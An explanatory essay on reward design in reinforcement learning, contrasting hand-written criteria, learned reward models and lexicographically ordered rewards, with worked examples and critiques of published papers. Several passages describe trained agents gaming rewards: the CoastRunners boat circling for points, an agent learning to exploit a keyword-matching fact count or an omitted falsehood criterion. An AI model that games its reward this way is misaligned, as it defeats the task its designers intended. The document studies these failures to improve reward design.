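# Hand-written criteria in reward learning: why they are easy to understand and where they generalise poorly

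## Rewards, learned rewards and what designers write in by hand

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more frequent. The reward function is the rule that assigns a score to every outcome, and the policy is what the machine has learned to do in each situation. In the textbook version, only the reward separates good behaviour from bad, so a machine trained on a poor reward function can learn to score very well while doing the wrong thing.

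A designer can write a reward function by hand or use reward learning, which infers the function from human demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. The learned function, now usually a neural network, is called a reward model. Many developers of chat assistants collect human comparisons of answers, train a reward model to predict which answers people choose, and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the main reason to learn a reward function is that success in many tasks is hard to define formally and hard to measure.

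In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop and a person. Four measurements matter in their simulation: the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person and how upright the cup stays. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, but the distance to them does not matter. A measurement that a reward function can use is called a feature. A feature together with the direction that counts as better (further from the laptop, more upright) is called a criterion.

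### From comparisons to weights

The simplest way to turn features into a score is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is the list of measurements and w is the list of weights. Suppose there are two features, the mug's distance from the laptop, weighted at 4 points per metre, and its distance from the person, weighted at 2 points per metre. Path A keeps the mug 0.6 metres from the laptop and 0.3 metres from the person, so it scores 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. Path B keeps it 0.2 metres from the laptop and 0.6 metres from the person, so it scores 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.

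To learn the weights from people's choices, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

With the scores above, the rule gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so a person with these weights would pick path A roughly three times in four. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 points would give 0.95.

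Learning uses the same rule in reverse, to infer the weights from the person's choices. Suppose the person picks B. The current weights gave that answer a probability of only 0.27, so the fitting procedure moves them in the direction that makes it more likely. For this answer, the direction is 0.73 × (φ(B) − φ(A)), which is −0.29 for the laptop weight and +0.22 for the person weight. Over many answers, the procedure finds the weights that make the full set of choices most probable.

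The formula uses only the difference between the two paths' scores, so adding ten points to every path changes nothing. More importantly, a feature that is the same on both paths drops out. If A and B hold the cup equally upright, the person's answer gives no information about how much uprightness is worth. None of this depends on the reward being a weighted sum. A neural network can produce r instead, and the fitting works the same way, but there is no list of terms to read afterwards.

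### How much the designer fixes

Even in the learned version, a person chose in advance to measure the distance to the laptop and to add the terms up. Anything about the reward that a person fixes before seeing the data is a hand-specified prior. These priors differ a good deal in how much they leave to be learned from the data.

A complete hand-written rule specifies the entire reward. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the walker, a standard simulated figure that has to learn to walk. Its reward combines a bonus for staying up, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for control effort. A designer chose these terms and how to combine them, and the reward uses no human judgement after that. Instead of weighting criteria, a designer can also rank them by importance, so that a later criterion counts only if all earlier ones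 tie. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) fixes only this ordered form and learns the reward functions within it from data.

Fixed features with learned weights leave more to the data. This is the mug example as worked above. The answers can move a weight anywhere, including to zero, but they cannot add a term. If the designer forgot the height above the table, every reward that the procedure can reach gives height a weight of exactly zero, and a million comparisons would not change that. It can go wrong in a less obvious way too. If the high paths in the data also happened to run far from the laptop, a person who cares about height would look like a person who cares about the laptop, and the fitted weight would be wrong for a feature that is on the list. (The list need not come from a person. Merker and colleagues note that designers can craft features by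 hand, learn them, or extract them with a language model from a description of the task.)

A soft prior fixes the least. It is a probability distribution over the weights, which the answers then update, and its width determines how soft it is. If the prior for the weight on distance to the apple is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 starts out about 270,000 times less likely than a weight of zero. If the options in each comparison differ in apple distance by enough that a weight of 0.5 predicts one answer with probability 0.73, while a weight of zero predicts it with probability 0.5, it would take about 33 of those answers in a row to cancel the prior, but only one if the standard deviation were 1.

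Merker and colleagues build a prior like this in three parts. A statistical test on the demonstrations picks out the features that the teacher attended to, and for those the prior keeps what the demonstrations indicated. For relevant features that the teacher neglected, the prior is flat, so only the answers to the method's questions count. For features that look irrelevant, such as the apple, it is narrow and centred on zero. The method then chooses the question whose answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, and these questions turn out to be about the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard method, which keeps the whole flawed impression from the demonstrations, by up to 30.8% when only a few questions were available. That is decent evidence that a confident wrong prior wastes questions. It is weaker evidence about writing criteria by hand, because the confident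 part of the prior comes from demonstrations and a language model estimates which features are irrelevant, while people supplied the shape of the distribution and the idea of editing it in blocks.

How much a written rule determines also depends on how the system uses it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues proposed treating a designer's written reward as evidence of what she wants, written with particular training situations in mind. The system infers her true aim from the reward and those situations, and plans cautiously in new ones. She may write the same formula as before, but the system allows for other readings of what she wanted.

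### What people want and how they choose

The Bradley-Terry rule is an assumption about people, not a prior about the reward. It assumes that people usually choose the option they value more, and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Designers often multiply the scores by a number β, called the rationality coefficient. With the one-point gap between paths A and B, the probability of choosing path A is 0.95 when β = 3 and 0.5 when β = 0.

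Learning from demonstrations also needs an assumption about how people choose their actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) list the three common ones: that the person acts optimally, that the person picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, or that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. They regard all three as far too simple for real people and doubt that anyone will find a fully correct model outside narrow domains.

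The two kinds of assumption are hard to tell apart in data, even though they are defined separately. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own attention level, which multiplies the weight. A person who does not care how near the mug comes to her has a weight of zero for that feature, while a person who cares a lot but was watching the laptop has an attention level of zero. The product is zero in both cases, so the model assigns each possible answer the same probability for both people. Merker and colleagues deal with this by telling people which features to look at before they answer, then assuming that they look only at those.

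*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that without assumptions of this kind, behaviour rules out no reward function, even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π, and a pair fits if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits with some planner, for instance one that outputs π whatever the reward. This is worse than the familiar ambiguities of reward learning. Some of those are harmless, like a constant added to every score, and others go away if one watches an optimal agent in enough different environments.

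Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of reward and planner. Suppose a woman carries her coffee too close to her laptop. She might want nothing and move by fixed habit, want to make exactly those movements for their own sake and plan perfectly, or want to avoid those movements and always choose the worst action for her goal. All three explanations are absurd, but each is easy to write down given a program for her behaviour, so none can be much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. The sensible explanation is that she wants a dry laptop and misjudges distances. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back, she wants a wet laptop but plans as if she wanted a dry one. This version produces the same behaviour, and its program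 is longer by little more than two minus signs.

The weakest step is the claim that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, which Mindermann and Armstrong themselves call a conjecture. In support, they point out that human biases take a great many numbers to describe, that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple method despite long effort. But a program for someone's entire behaviour is long too, and the shortest one might happen to compute her real wants and errors along the way. The problem of the evil twin does not depend on the conjecture, because a program can minimise as easily as it can maximise, and a difference of a few bits in program length seems a poor basis for deciding what a person wants.

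So the missing piece has to come from outside the observations. Mindermann and Armstrong call it a normative assumption. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) later warned against reading the result as radical scepticism, the view that nobody can know what anybody wants. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational", are enough because they let a learning system interpret psychology papers and fiction as evidence about preferences. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that a few examples do not separate them, and the system goes wrong on cases the labels don't cover. He does not claim to know which scenario is right.

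The result means that designers must make some assumption about the reward or the planner, but it does not force them to write criteria by hand. A designer who fixes the Bradley-Terry rule, for example, is making an assumption about the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead trains on behaviour from tasks whose rewards are already known and learns to map behaviour straight to rewards. This removes the need for an explicit model of people, but someone must supply the known rewards, and the people in training must behave like the people it is later used on.

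Moving the assumption from the reward to the person can also introduce errors. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result that, in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst case, and some errors are harmless. For example, with unlimited data, the exponential model still leads to the right optimal policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other. For comparisons, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a single fixed β cannot describe people whose errors are systematic, and reports that varying β improves the learned rewards even when bias is detected imperfectly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead studied whether people can be influenced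 to choose more like the model.

### The argument for a trade-off

A designer therefore has to assume something, and has a real choice about how much of the reward to write by hand. The case for thinking that this choice involves a sacrifice goes like this:

1. A reward written by a person can be understood in full. Someone can state what every term means and how the terms combine, and could apply the rule with pencil and paper.
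2. A person can write down only part of what matters.
3. Where the list is incomplete the reward misranks cases, and optimisation seeks those cases out.
4. A learned model captures more, through terms that nobody defined.

A reward therefore gains full meaning only by losing coverage. Coverage is the share of cases met in use for which the reward contains what it needs to rank them correctly.

Each step has its advantages. The walker's reward takes one sentence to explain. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what a suitable reward function would be for a household robot, and it is hard to imagine a list that anyone would consider complete. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a way to score highly by crashing round in circles. Bewley and Lecue, in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning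 with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, complain that earlier methods of learning from preferences gave people no readable reward structure for judging whether the reward was sound.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a similar historical account in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*. Developers of language models began with rules because they were simple and transparent, moved to learned rewards when the cases became too varied, found those rewards hard to interpret, and started to combine the two. This history does not show that developers had to take that path. Bewley and Lecue addressed the interpretability problem by learning a reward in the form of a tree, which suggests that learned rewards are hard to interpret partly because they are usually neural networks.

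The argument also has a logical gap. Its premises describe a reward written entirely by hand and a reward learned without named terms, but its conclusion also covers everything in between. In the mug example, the reward has four hand-chosen features and learned weights. If the designer notices that the arm's speed near the person also matters and adds it as a fifth feature, the reward covers more cases and every term still has a meaning, so there is no trade-off. The conclusion holds only if, past some point, the missing features are ones that nobody can name, or are so numerous that nobody could apply the list by hand.

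## Sorting criteria, worked through

A designer who ranks her criteria has to decide only whether facts or brevity matter more, not how many extra words one fact is worth. A lower criterion then counts only when the higher ones tie, just as the second letter of a word counts in alphabetical order only when the first letters match. Mathematicians therefore call this a lexicographic order.

To define it, give each answer a list of scores u = (u₁, …, u_d), with the most important first and higher always better. In the definition that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use, u beats v if there is a position k where

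u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁ and uₖ > vₖ.

In other words, the first criterion on which the two answers differ decides, and if they differ on none, they tie. (Take-the-best, a rule of thumb that psychologists study, has the same form.)

Suppose a designer sorts a chat assistant's answers by whether they are safe (0 or 1), then by how many of four required facts they contain, then by word count, with shorter answers ranked higher. The last two columns of the table show the results of scoring the same answers with two weighted sums.

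| Answer | Safe | Facts | Words | 10·safe + 2·facts − 0.01·words | 55·safe + 11·facts − 0.01·words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 120 | 14.8 | 86.8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 90 | 15.1 | 87.1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 60 | 7.4 | 43.4 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 400 | 14.0 | 95.0 |

The sorted order is D, B, A, C. C comes last because it is the only unsafe answer. D comes first because it has more facts than A or B. A and B have the same number of facts, so B comes before A because it is shorter. The first weighted sum gives the order B, A, D, C. Its weights let one extra fact offset 200 extra words, and D has one more fact than B but is 310 words longer.

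The second weighted sum restores the sorted order for any set of answers under 1,000 words. The length scores of two such answers differ by less than 10 points, while a single fact is worth 11. Their combined scores for facts and length differ by less than 44 + 10 = 54 points, while safety is worth 55. The general method is to make one step on each criterion worth more than all the lower criteria combined.

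The recipe needs a limit on every criterion. Without the word limit, a safe answer with four facts and 1,300 words scores 86, while a safe answer with three facts and 100 words scores 87, so the order flips. The weights also grow quickly. With ten criteria, each scored from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, the last can have a weight of 1, but the first needs a weight of 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion. A computer that stores the total to seven significant digits would lose the last few criteria.

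### What sorting rules out

Doing better on a later criterion never makes up for doing worse on an earlier one. A five-word refusal with no facts outranks C, and would outrank an unsafe answer of any quality. Many designers would want that for safety. It is harder to defend for the next criterion, the number of facts, where a 5,000-word answer with four facts beats a 50-word answer with three. A designer who thinks a fact is worth about 200 words can't express that trade-off by sorting.

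In return she avoids having to choose weights, which is often very hard. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that weights are natural when everything has a price, but that objectives are usually measured in different units, such as money, time and carbon emissions, with no obvious exchange rate between them.

Measuring an early criterion more precisely can make a sorted reward worse, because later criteria matter only when answers tie on the earlier ones. In the example, safety has two levels, so answers often tie on it and are then compared on facts. Suppose the designer replaces the 0 or 1 with a classifier's estimate to three decimal places. If all 1,000 values were equally likely, two answers would tie on safety once in 1,000 comparisons, and the number of facts would matter only then. Length would matter once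 in 5,000 comparisons if the five possible fact counts were also equally likely. An answer with a safety estimate of 0.974 and no facts would beat one with 0.973 and all four. In practice, the assistant would be training on only one of the three criteria.

Answers that match on every criterion tie, even if they differ in other ways. Suppose a false date is added to answer B without changing its length, its safety or its required facts. Both versions score (1, 3, 90), so the rule ranks them equally. If the false version is one word shorter, it ranks higher. A model trained on this rule can learn to exploit the omission. The designer can add a criterion for false statements, but she then has to decide whether one false statement should outweigh all four required facts or never outweigh even one.

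### When one number is not enough

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no formula can turn some sorted orders into a single-number score. Suppose safety and brevity can each take any value from 0 to 1, safety comes first, and some score U reproduces the order. At every safety level s, the briefest answer must score higher than the longest, which leaves a gap between U(s, 0) and U(s, 1). Gaps for different safety levels cannot overlap, because every answer at a higher level must outscore every answer at a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every safety level would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) gives the same result when both values must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

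This matters less for written answers, because a score that reproduces their sorted order always exists, though it may be an awkward one. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) includes Debreu's general condition for a score to exist, and notes that any countable set of options has such a score. A set is countable if its members can be listed one after another, and all possible texts can be listed this way.

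The problem returns in a form that does affect training, because a policy's answers vary by chance and reinforcement learning raises their average score. With the weights 55, 11 and 0.01, a policy that always gives safe answers with three facts in 100 words averages 87. A policy that always includes all four facts in 100 words but is unsafe once in 100 answers averages 97.45. Although the weights sort individual answers perfectly, a policy that gains a fourth fact in every answer can be unsafe in up to one answer in five before its average falls below that of the safe policy. Raising the safety weight to 55,000 lowers that limit to one in 5,000, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

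Shakerinava and colleagues trace this to the Continuity axiom. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences over gambles satisfy Continuity and three other axioms behaves as if she maximised the average of a single number. Continuity requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Someone who refuses any risk of r, however small, violates it. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if only the other three axioms hold, the single number is replaced by a list of numbers, which the person averages one by one and compares lexicographically.

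Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to decisions made over time. They add an axiom called Memorylessness, under which past events do not change which of two futures is better, unless an event makes all futures equally good. They then introduce an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe gamble. If Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, exactly two numbers are enough to rank policies. The first tracks the probability of avoiding the disaster, and the second ranks policies that are equally safe. In their small example, an agent gives up a large reward when another route is safer, but takes the larger reward when both routes are equally risky.

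With a list of numbers, as with an ordinary reward, some fixed policy without any randomness is best from every starting point if future rewards are discounted. The main alternative is to maximise one reward while holding another within a limit. Its best policy may have to pick actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts. This approach also needs a numerical limit. In a path-planning example, either a risk penalty or a risk limit above zero can send the agent on a short cut through the unsafe region, while lexicographic planning sends it around.

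These axioms describe what follows if someone refuses every trade-off, which Shakerinava and colleagues concede may be uncommon in practice. In most real settings, every action carries some risk, and no two risks are exactly equal. An agent that followed the rule strictly would then give up any reward for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, the same problem as with the three-decimal classifier, but with probabilities instead of safety estimates.

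### Training on ordered rewards

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways to train an agent on a ranked list of rewards. The first estimates, separately for each reward, how much the agent will collect after each possible action. To choose an action, the agent keeps those whose estimate for the first reward is within a small tolerance τ of the best. Among these, it keeps the ones within τ of the best on the second reward, and so on down the list, then picks at random from the actions that remain.

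Say three moves have estimates for (safety, progress) of (−0.10, 5), (−0.11, 9) and (−0.40, 12). With τ = 0.02, the first two pass the safety round, and the agent picks the second because its progress estimate is higher. With τ = 0.001, only the first passes. When the agent updates its estimate for a lower-priority reward, it considers only future actions that pass the higher-priority rounds, so the estimate excludes progress that the agent could make only by being unsafe later.

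The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates are noisy and would almost never tie. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on learning, the method finds a lexicographically best policy in problems with finitely many states and actions if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. That gap is generally unknowable beforehand. For any other τ, they prove only that the loss on each of the top two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 10, so a small per-step tolerance can add up to a large loss over a long task.

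The second method adjusts the policy directly. It raises the first reward as far as it can, then raises the second while keeping the first within a tolerance of the level it reached. A multiplier on the first reward grows when that reward is too low and shrinks when it is higher than the tolerance requires. These updates all run at the same time, with slower learning rates for the lower-priority rewards. At any moment the training signal is an ordinary weighted sum, but the algorithm keeps changing the weights, so the designer doesn't have to find values like 55 and 11 in advance.

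Skalse and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks in which the first criterion was to avoid a safety cost and the second was to earn reward. When balancing a pole on a cart, their agents learned fairly safe behaviour, and the two that adjusted the policy directly reduced the safety cost more but earned less reward. On a grid with unsafe squares, the agent using the action-by-action method was the safest but earned no reward. The two policy-adjusting agents were about as safe there as the better rival methods and earned the most reward.

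In the third task, driving through a busy intersection, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, since the agent at least makes progress on the second criterion. For a safety criterion, it looks like a serious weakness, because a car that can't learn to avoid collisions still learns to reach its destination. The agent can prioritise the first criterion only when it can detect differences on it, and here it detected almost none. The methods also don't guarantee safety during training.

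### Letting close scores tie

Counting small differences on an early criterion as ties softens the order, but using a fixed threshold for ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose a designer treats safety estimates within 0.05 of each other as equal, and compares X (0.90 safe, four facts), Y (0.94, three facts) and Z (0.98, two facts). X and Y tie on safety, so X wins on facts. Y and Z also tie on safety, so Y wins on facts. But X and Z are 0.08 apart, so Z beats X on safety. Each answer loses to one of the others, so the rule can't pick a best one.

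Measuring from the best available option, as Skalse and colleagues do with τ, avoids the circle. With all three answers present, the rule keeps those scoring at least 0.93, which removes X, and Y wins on facts. If Z is absent, X stays in and beats Y. There is always a winner, but whether it is X or Y depends on whether Z is present, even though Z would not win.

Tercan and Prabhu instead study a fixed threshold, which clips each score at a level the designer considers good enough. With safety clipped at 0.90, X, Y and Z all count as 0.90, and X wins regardless of which other options are available. Tercan and Prabhu compare a threshold, "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with a tolerance measured from the best, "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". In the earlier example, a threshold of three facts makes A, B and D tie on facts. Length then breaks the tie, and the order becomes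 B, A, D, C, the same as with the first set of weights. A threshold can therefore express some of what the designer wanted from an exchange rate, but she again has to choose a number.

Thresholds also make learning harder in tasks that unfold over time. Suppose a traveller's first priority is to arrive within 30 minutes, and her second is to spend as little as possible. She reaches a junction where a toll road takes 10 more minutes and a free road takes 20. She should take the free road if she has been travelling for 5 minutes, but the toll road if she has been travelling for 20. The best action at the same junction depends on the past, so these preferences break Memorylessness. Q-learning, the standard way to learn the value of each action, assumes that the past doesn't matter once the present situation is known. Adding the elapsed time to the description of the situation would fix this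 case, but there would then be many more situations to learn about.

According to Tercan and Prabhu, versions of Q-learning with thresholds perform very poorly in most cases, including the common one where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to take a good route. They propose an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective still below its threshold, and removes from each step anything that would harm more important objectives. They demonstrate the algorithm only on benchmark problems, and describe it only as a potential solution.

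Developers of language models now face the same choice between adding and sorting. Many training methods score several answers to one question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. The difference from the average is called the advantage. If a correct answer has an advantage of +0.3 for correctness and −0.8 for length, the sum is −0.5, so training makes that answer less likely even though it is correct. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this advantage priority inversion, but also criticises strict priority for discarding useful information from the lesser rewards. It combines the two advantages unequally so that the main one keeps its priority. *CONCUR* (2026) applies the priority to each pair of answers in a group, using their scores directly.

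*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang and Campos, 2026) instead trains one specialist model per objective and has a student model learn from them. For each of the student's answers, the method finds the highest-ranked objective on which the answer falls short, uses the correction from that objective's specialist, and removes the parts that oppose higher-ranked specialists. On three mathematics benchmarks, picking the specialist this way worked better than picking one at random, and the student kept more of the top-priority skills than with rival methods. These results support using some order over none, but outperforming random choice is fairly weak evidence for the particular order.

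### A checklist that reverses its own order

*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains a small language model to propose research ideas. A second language model, the judge, marks each idea 0 or 1 on nine items. The five primary items are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks, and a method that can test the claim. The four secondary items are layout, writing, innovation and length. The paper calls the training reward lexicographic and describes the principle as a strict hierarchy, in which an idea must satisfy the primary objectives before the secondary ones count.

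Under the printed formula, if an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets, primary and secondary. This doesn't always put primary items first. The table compares it with 5 × primary + secondary, which does, because one primary item adds 5 and all four secondary items together add only 4.

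| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward as printed | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones scores 7, the highest reward possible. An idea that meets all five primary items scores 5, the same as one that meets a single primary item but is well written, innovative, and of the right length and layout, which covers all four secondary items. An idea with three primary items and two or more secondary ones loses reward if it meets a fourth primary item. The lines of the formula were probably not swapped by mistake, because the text describes the same two cases and gives reasons for them. Counting all items is meant to encourage progress early in training, and counting only primary items is meant to stop secondary items from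 diluting the signal later. Each reason is sensible by itself, but the scores are misleading when compared across the two cases, as happens in training whenever a group contains ideas of both kinds.

Revision makes the problem worse. During training, the model writes a draft, receives the judge's criticisms and revises, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for all versions. A model that scores 7 on its draft and then fixes both remaining primary faults scores 5 on the revision, for a total of 12. A model that leaves the faults alone scores 7 again, for a total of 14. If these were the only two attempts in a group, the better revision would fall below the average of 13, so training would make it less likely.

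It is hard to tell whether this did much harm in practice. On 96 test cases, the trained model's drafts met about 1.5 primary items on average, and its revised ideas met about 3.2. If training looked similar, most drafts fell short of the full count of primary items, where the reward is just the sum of nine equal items and the jump never applies. But a different judge marked the test, so the marks during training may have been higher. The paper attributes weak innovation and length scores to the strict priority of scientific rigour. Compared with the untrained model after revision, however, innovation rose from 0.41 to 0.47, which is within the margin of error, and only length fell, from 0.33 to 0.18. This is weak evidence that the model sacrificed innovation and length for rigour, and the reward as printed would not reliably have favoured doing so.

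Finding the fault took two additions and no access to the model, the data or the code. If a neural network had learned the same reward, a reader would have had to score many ideas and notice that some better ones scored lower. A readable rule is easy to check, but someone still has to work through cases, and a reader who sees the word "lexicographic" may be tempted to skip them. The check also covers only how *EvoIdeator* combines the nine marks. The judge still decides whether a research plan is "practically feasible", and the formula doesn't show how.

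## What it means to understand a reward in full

*EvoIdeator* uses a reward that can be stated line by line, but that reward could still penalise a better idea. So it matters whether "understanding" a written reward means knowing what each term measures, how the terms combine into a score, or what a machine will do once it has learned to score as highly as it can.

Zachary Lipton drew related distinctions for predictive models in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). He calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation step has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A weighted sum of 5,000 named measurements is decomposable but not simulatable, because it would take too long to compute by hand. Lipton argued that linear models and lists of rules are not always easier to understand than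 neural networks, since a long enough list can be harder to follow than a small network.

The rule that sorted answers A to D is simulatable, and it is decomposable as long as its three criteria mean what their names suggest. But Lipton was writing about models whose output is the final product, such as a diagnosis. A reward produces only a score, and training turns scores into a policy. A designer can simulate the reward if she can score any answer she sees, but to simulate the policy she would also have to find the highest-scoring answers among all those a model could write.

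### When a name and a measurement differ

The sorting rule counts how many of four required facts an answer contains. Suppose the question is how to take paracetamol, and the facts are the dose, the gap between doses, the daily limit and a warning about liver disease. The simplest program searches the answer for "500 mg", "four hours", "4 g" and "liver disease". An answer of only those eight words gets full marks for facts. If it passes the safety check, it outranks D, which has the same facts in 400 words, and therefore everything else in the table. Yet a reader could not tell whether "four hours" is the gap between doses or how long the relief lasts.

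The designer fully understands how her criteria combine, but she misunderstands the word "contains". She takes it to mean that the answer tells the reader the fact, while the program checks only that certain characters appear, so "Never take 500 mg" would earn the same credit.

A written rule therefore shows how its terms combine, but it shows what they measure only if their names are accurate. In the mug example the names are nearly accurate, because "distance to the laptop in metres" measures roughly what it sounds like. For a chat assistant, most of what a designer cares about is much harder to measure. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) distinguishes rewards that are complex because they have many features from rewards that are complex because a single feature is hard to interpret. The designer can require that the facts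 appear in full sentences, and then that those sentences be about the right drug, but each fix covers only a case she has thought of.

### From the formula to the behaviour

Even with accurate names, it can be hard to see what a reward will lead to. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving example in which a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Although the order looks right, this reward favours driving over staying parked whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. A car that crashes on one trip in ten, for example, averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The weighted score for chat answers similarly accepted some unsafe answers in exchange for an extra fact.

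Experienced researchers make mistakes with driving rewards too. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) applied eight sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Failing a check does not prove that a car would drive badly, but the researchers who published these rewards missed the flaws even though they could read every term.

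Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people write rewards. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and more than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The names "hungry" and "thirsty" match the measurements exactly and there is no formula to work out, so the only difficult part is predicting how the agent will behave.

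Even so, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. Booth and colleagues computed the best policies directly, so weak learning algorithms don't explain the failures. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were close together, compared with 47% when food and water were as far apart as possible.

One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The participant reasoned sensibly that being neither is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. But the policy that earns the most reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

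Rough arithmetic shows why an agent can do better by never leaving the water. An agent that stays there is always hungry and is thirsty about one step in eleven, so it averages about 0.18 reward per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. The agent gets there without becoming thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). On those trips, it earns 2.7 on the way, about 10 from eating until it becomes thirsty, and −9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On the other trips, it turns back without eating and loses reward overall.

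This participant had ranked the four situations by how good each one is to be in, as 83% of the group did. But the agent collects its reward on every step, so a small bonus for a mediocre situation adds up if the agent can stay there. Only about 30% of participants said anything that showed they had considered this. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Booth and colleagues also report a reward by the same participant that gives 0.5 for exactly that situation and fails when food and water are far apart. (They don't say which came first.)

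Participants had only an hour with an unfamiliar game, and more testing might have caught many of these errors. The study also supports written rewards in one respect, since a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked in every layout, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added rewards for intermediate steps. In harder tasks there is often good reason to do this, because a machine that gets no reward until it succeeds may never learn how. Designers then usually adjust the extra rewards by trial and error, as 92% of the 24 practitioners in a separate survey by Booth and colleagues said they had done for their latest reward.

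The behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm. Over 5,000 training episodes, one of the participants' rewards led to about 232,000 steps without hunger with one algorithm, but only 107 with another. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed when trained on them, then repeated this with a different learning rate, which controls how much the agent changes after each experience. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11, where 1 would mean they were identical. The learning rate doesn't change which policy is best under a reward, so nobody could have predicted these differences from the four numbers alone.

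### Helping people predict behaviour

Choosing between two finished rewards can be hard, though it should be easier than writing one. Using the same grid world, Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners an expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes and asked them which of two rewards matched it better. With only the rewards to go on, they picked the one that produced better agents 65% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. More than half did no better than guessing. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

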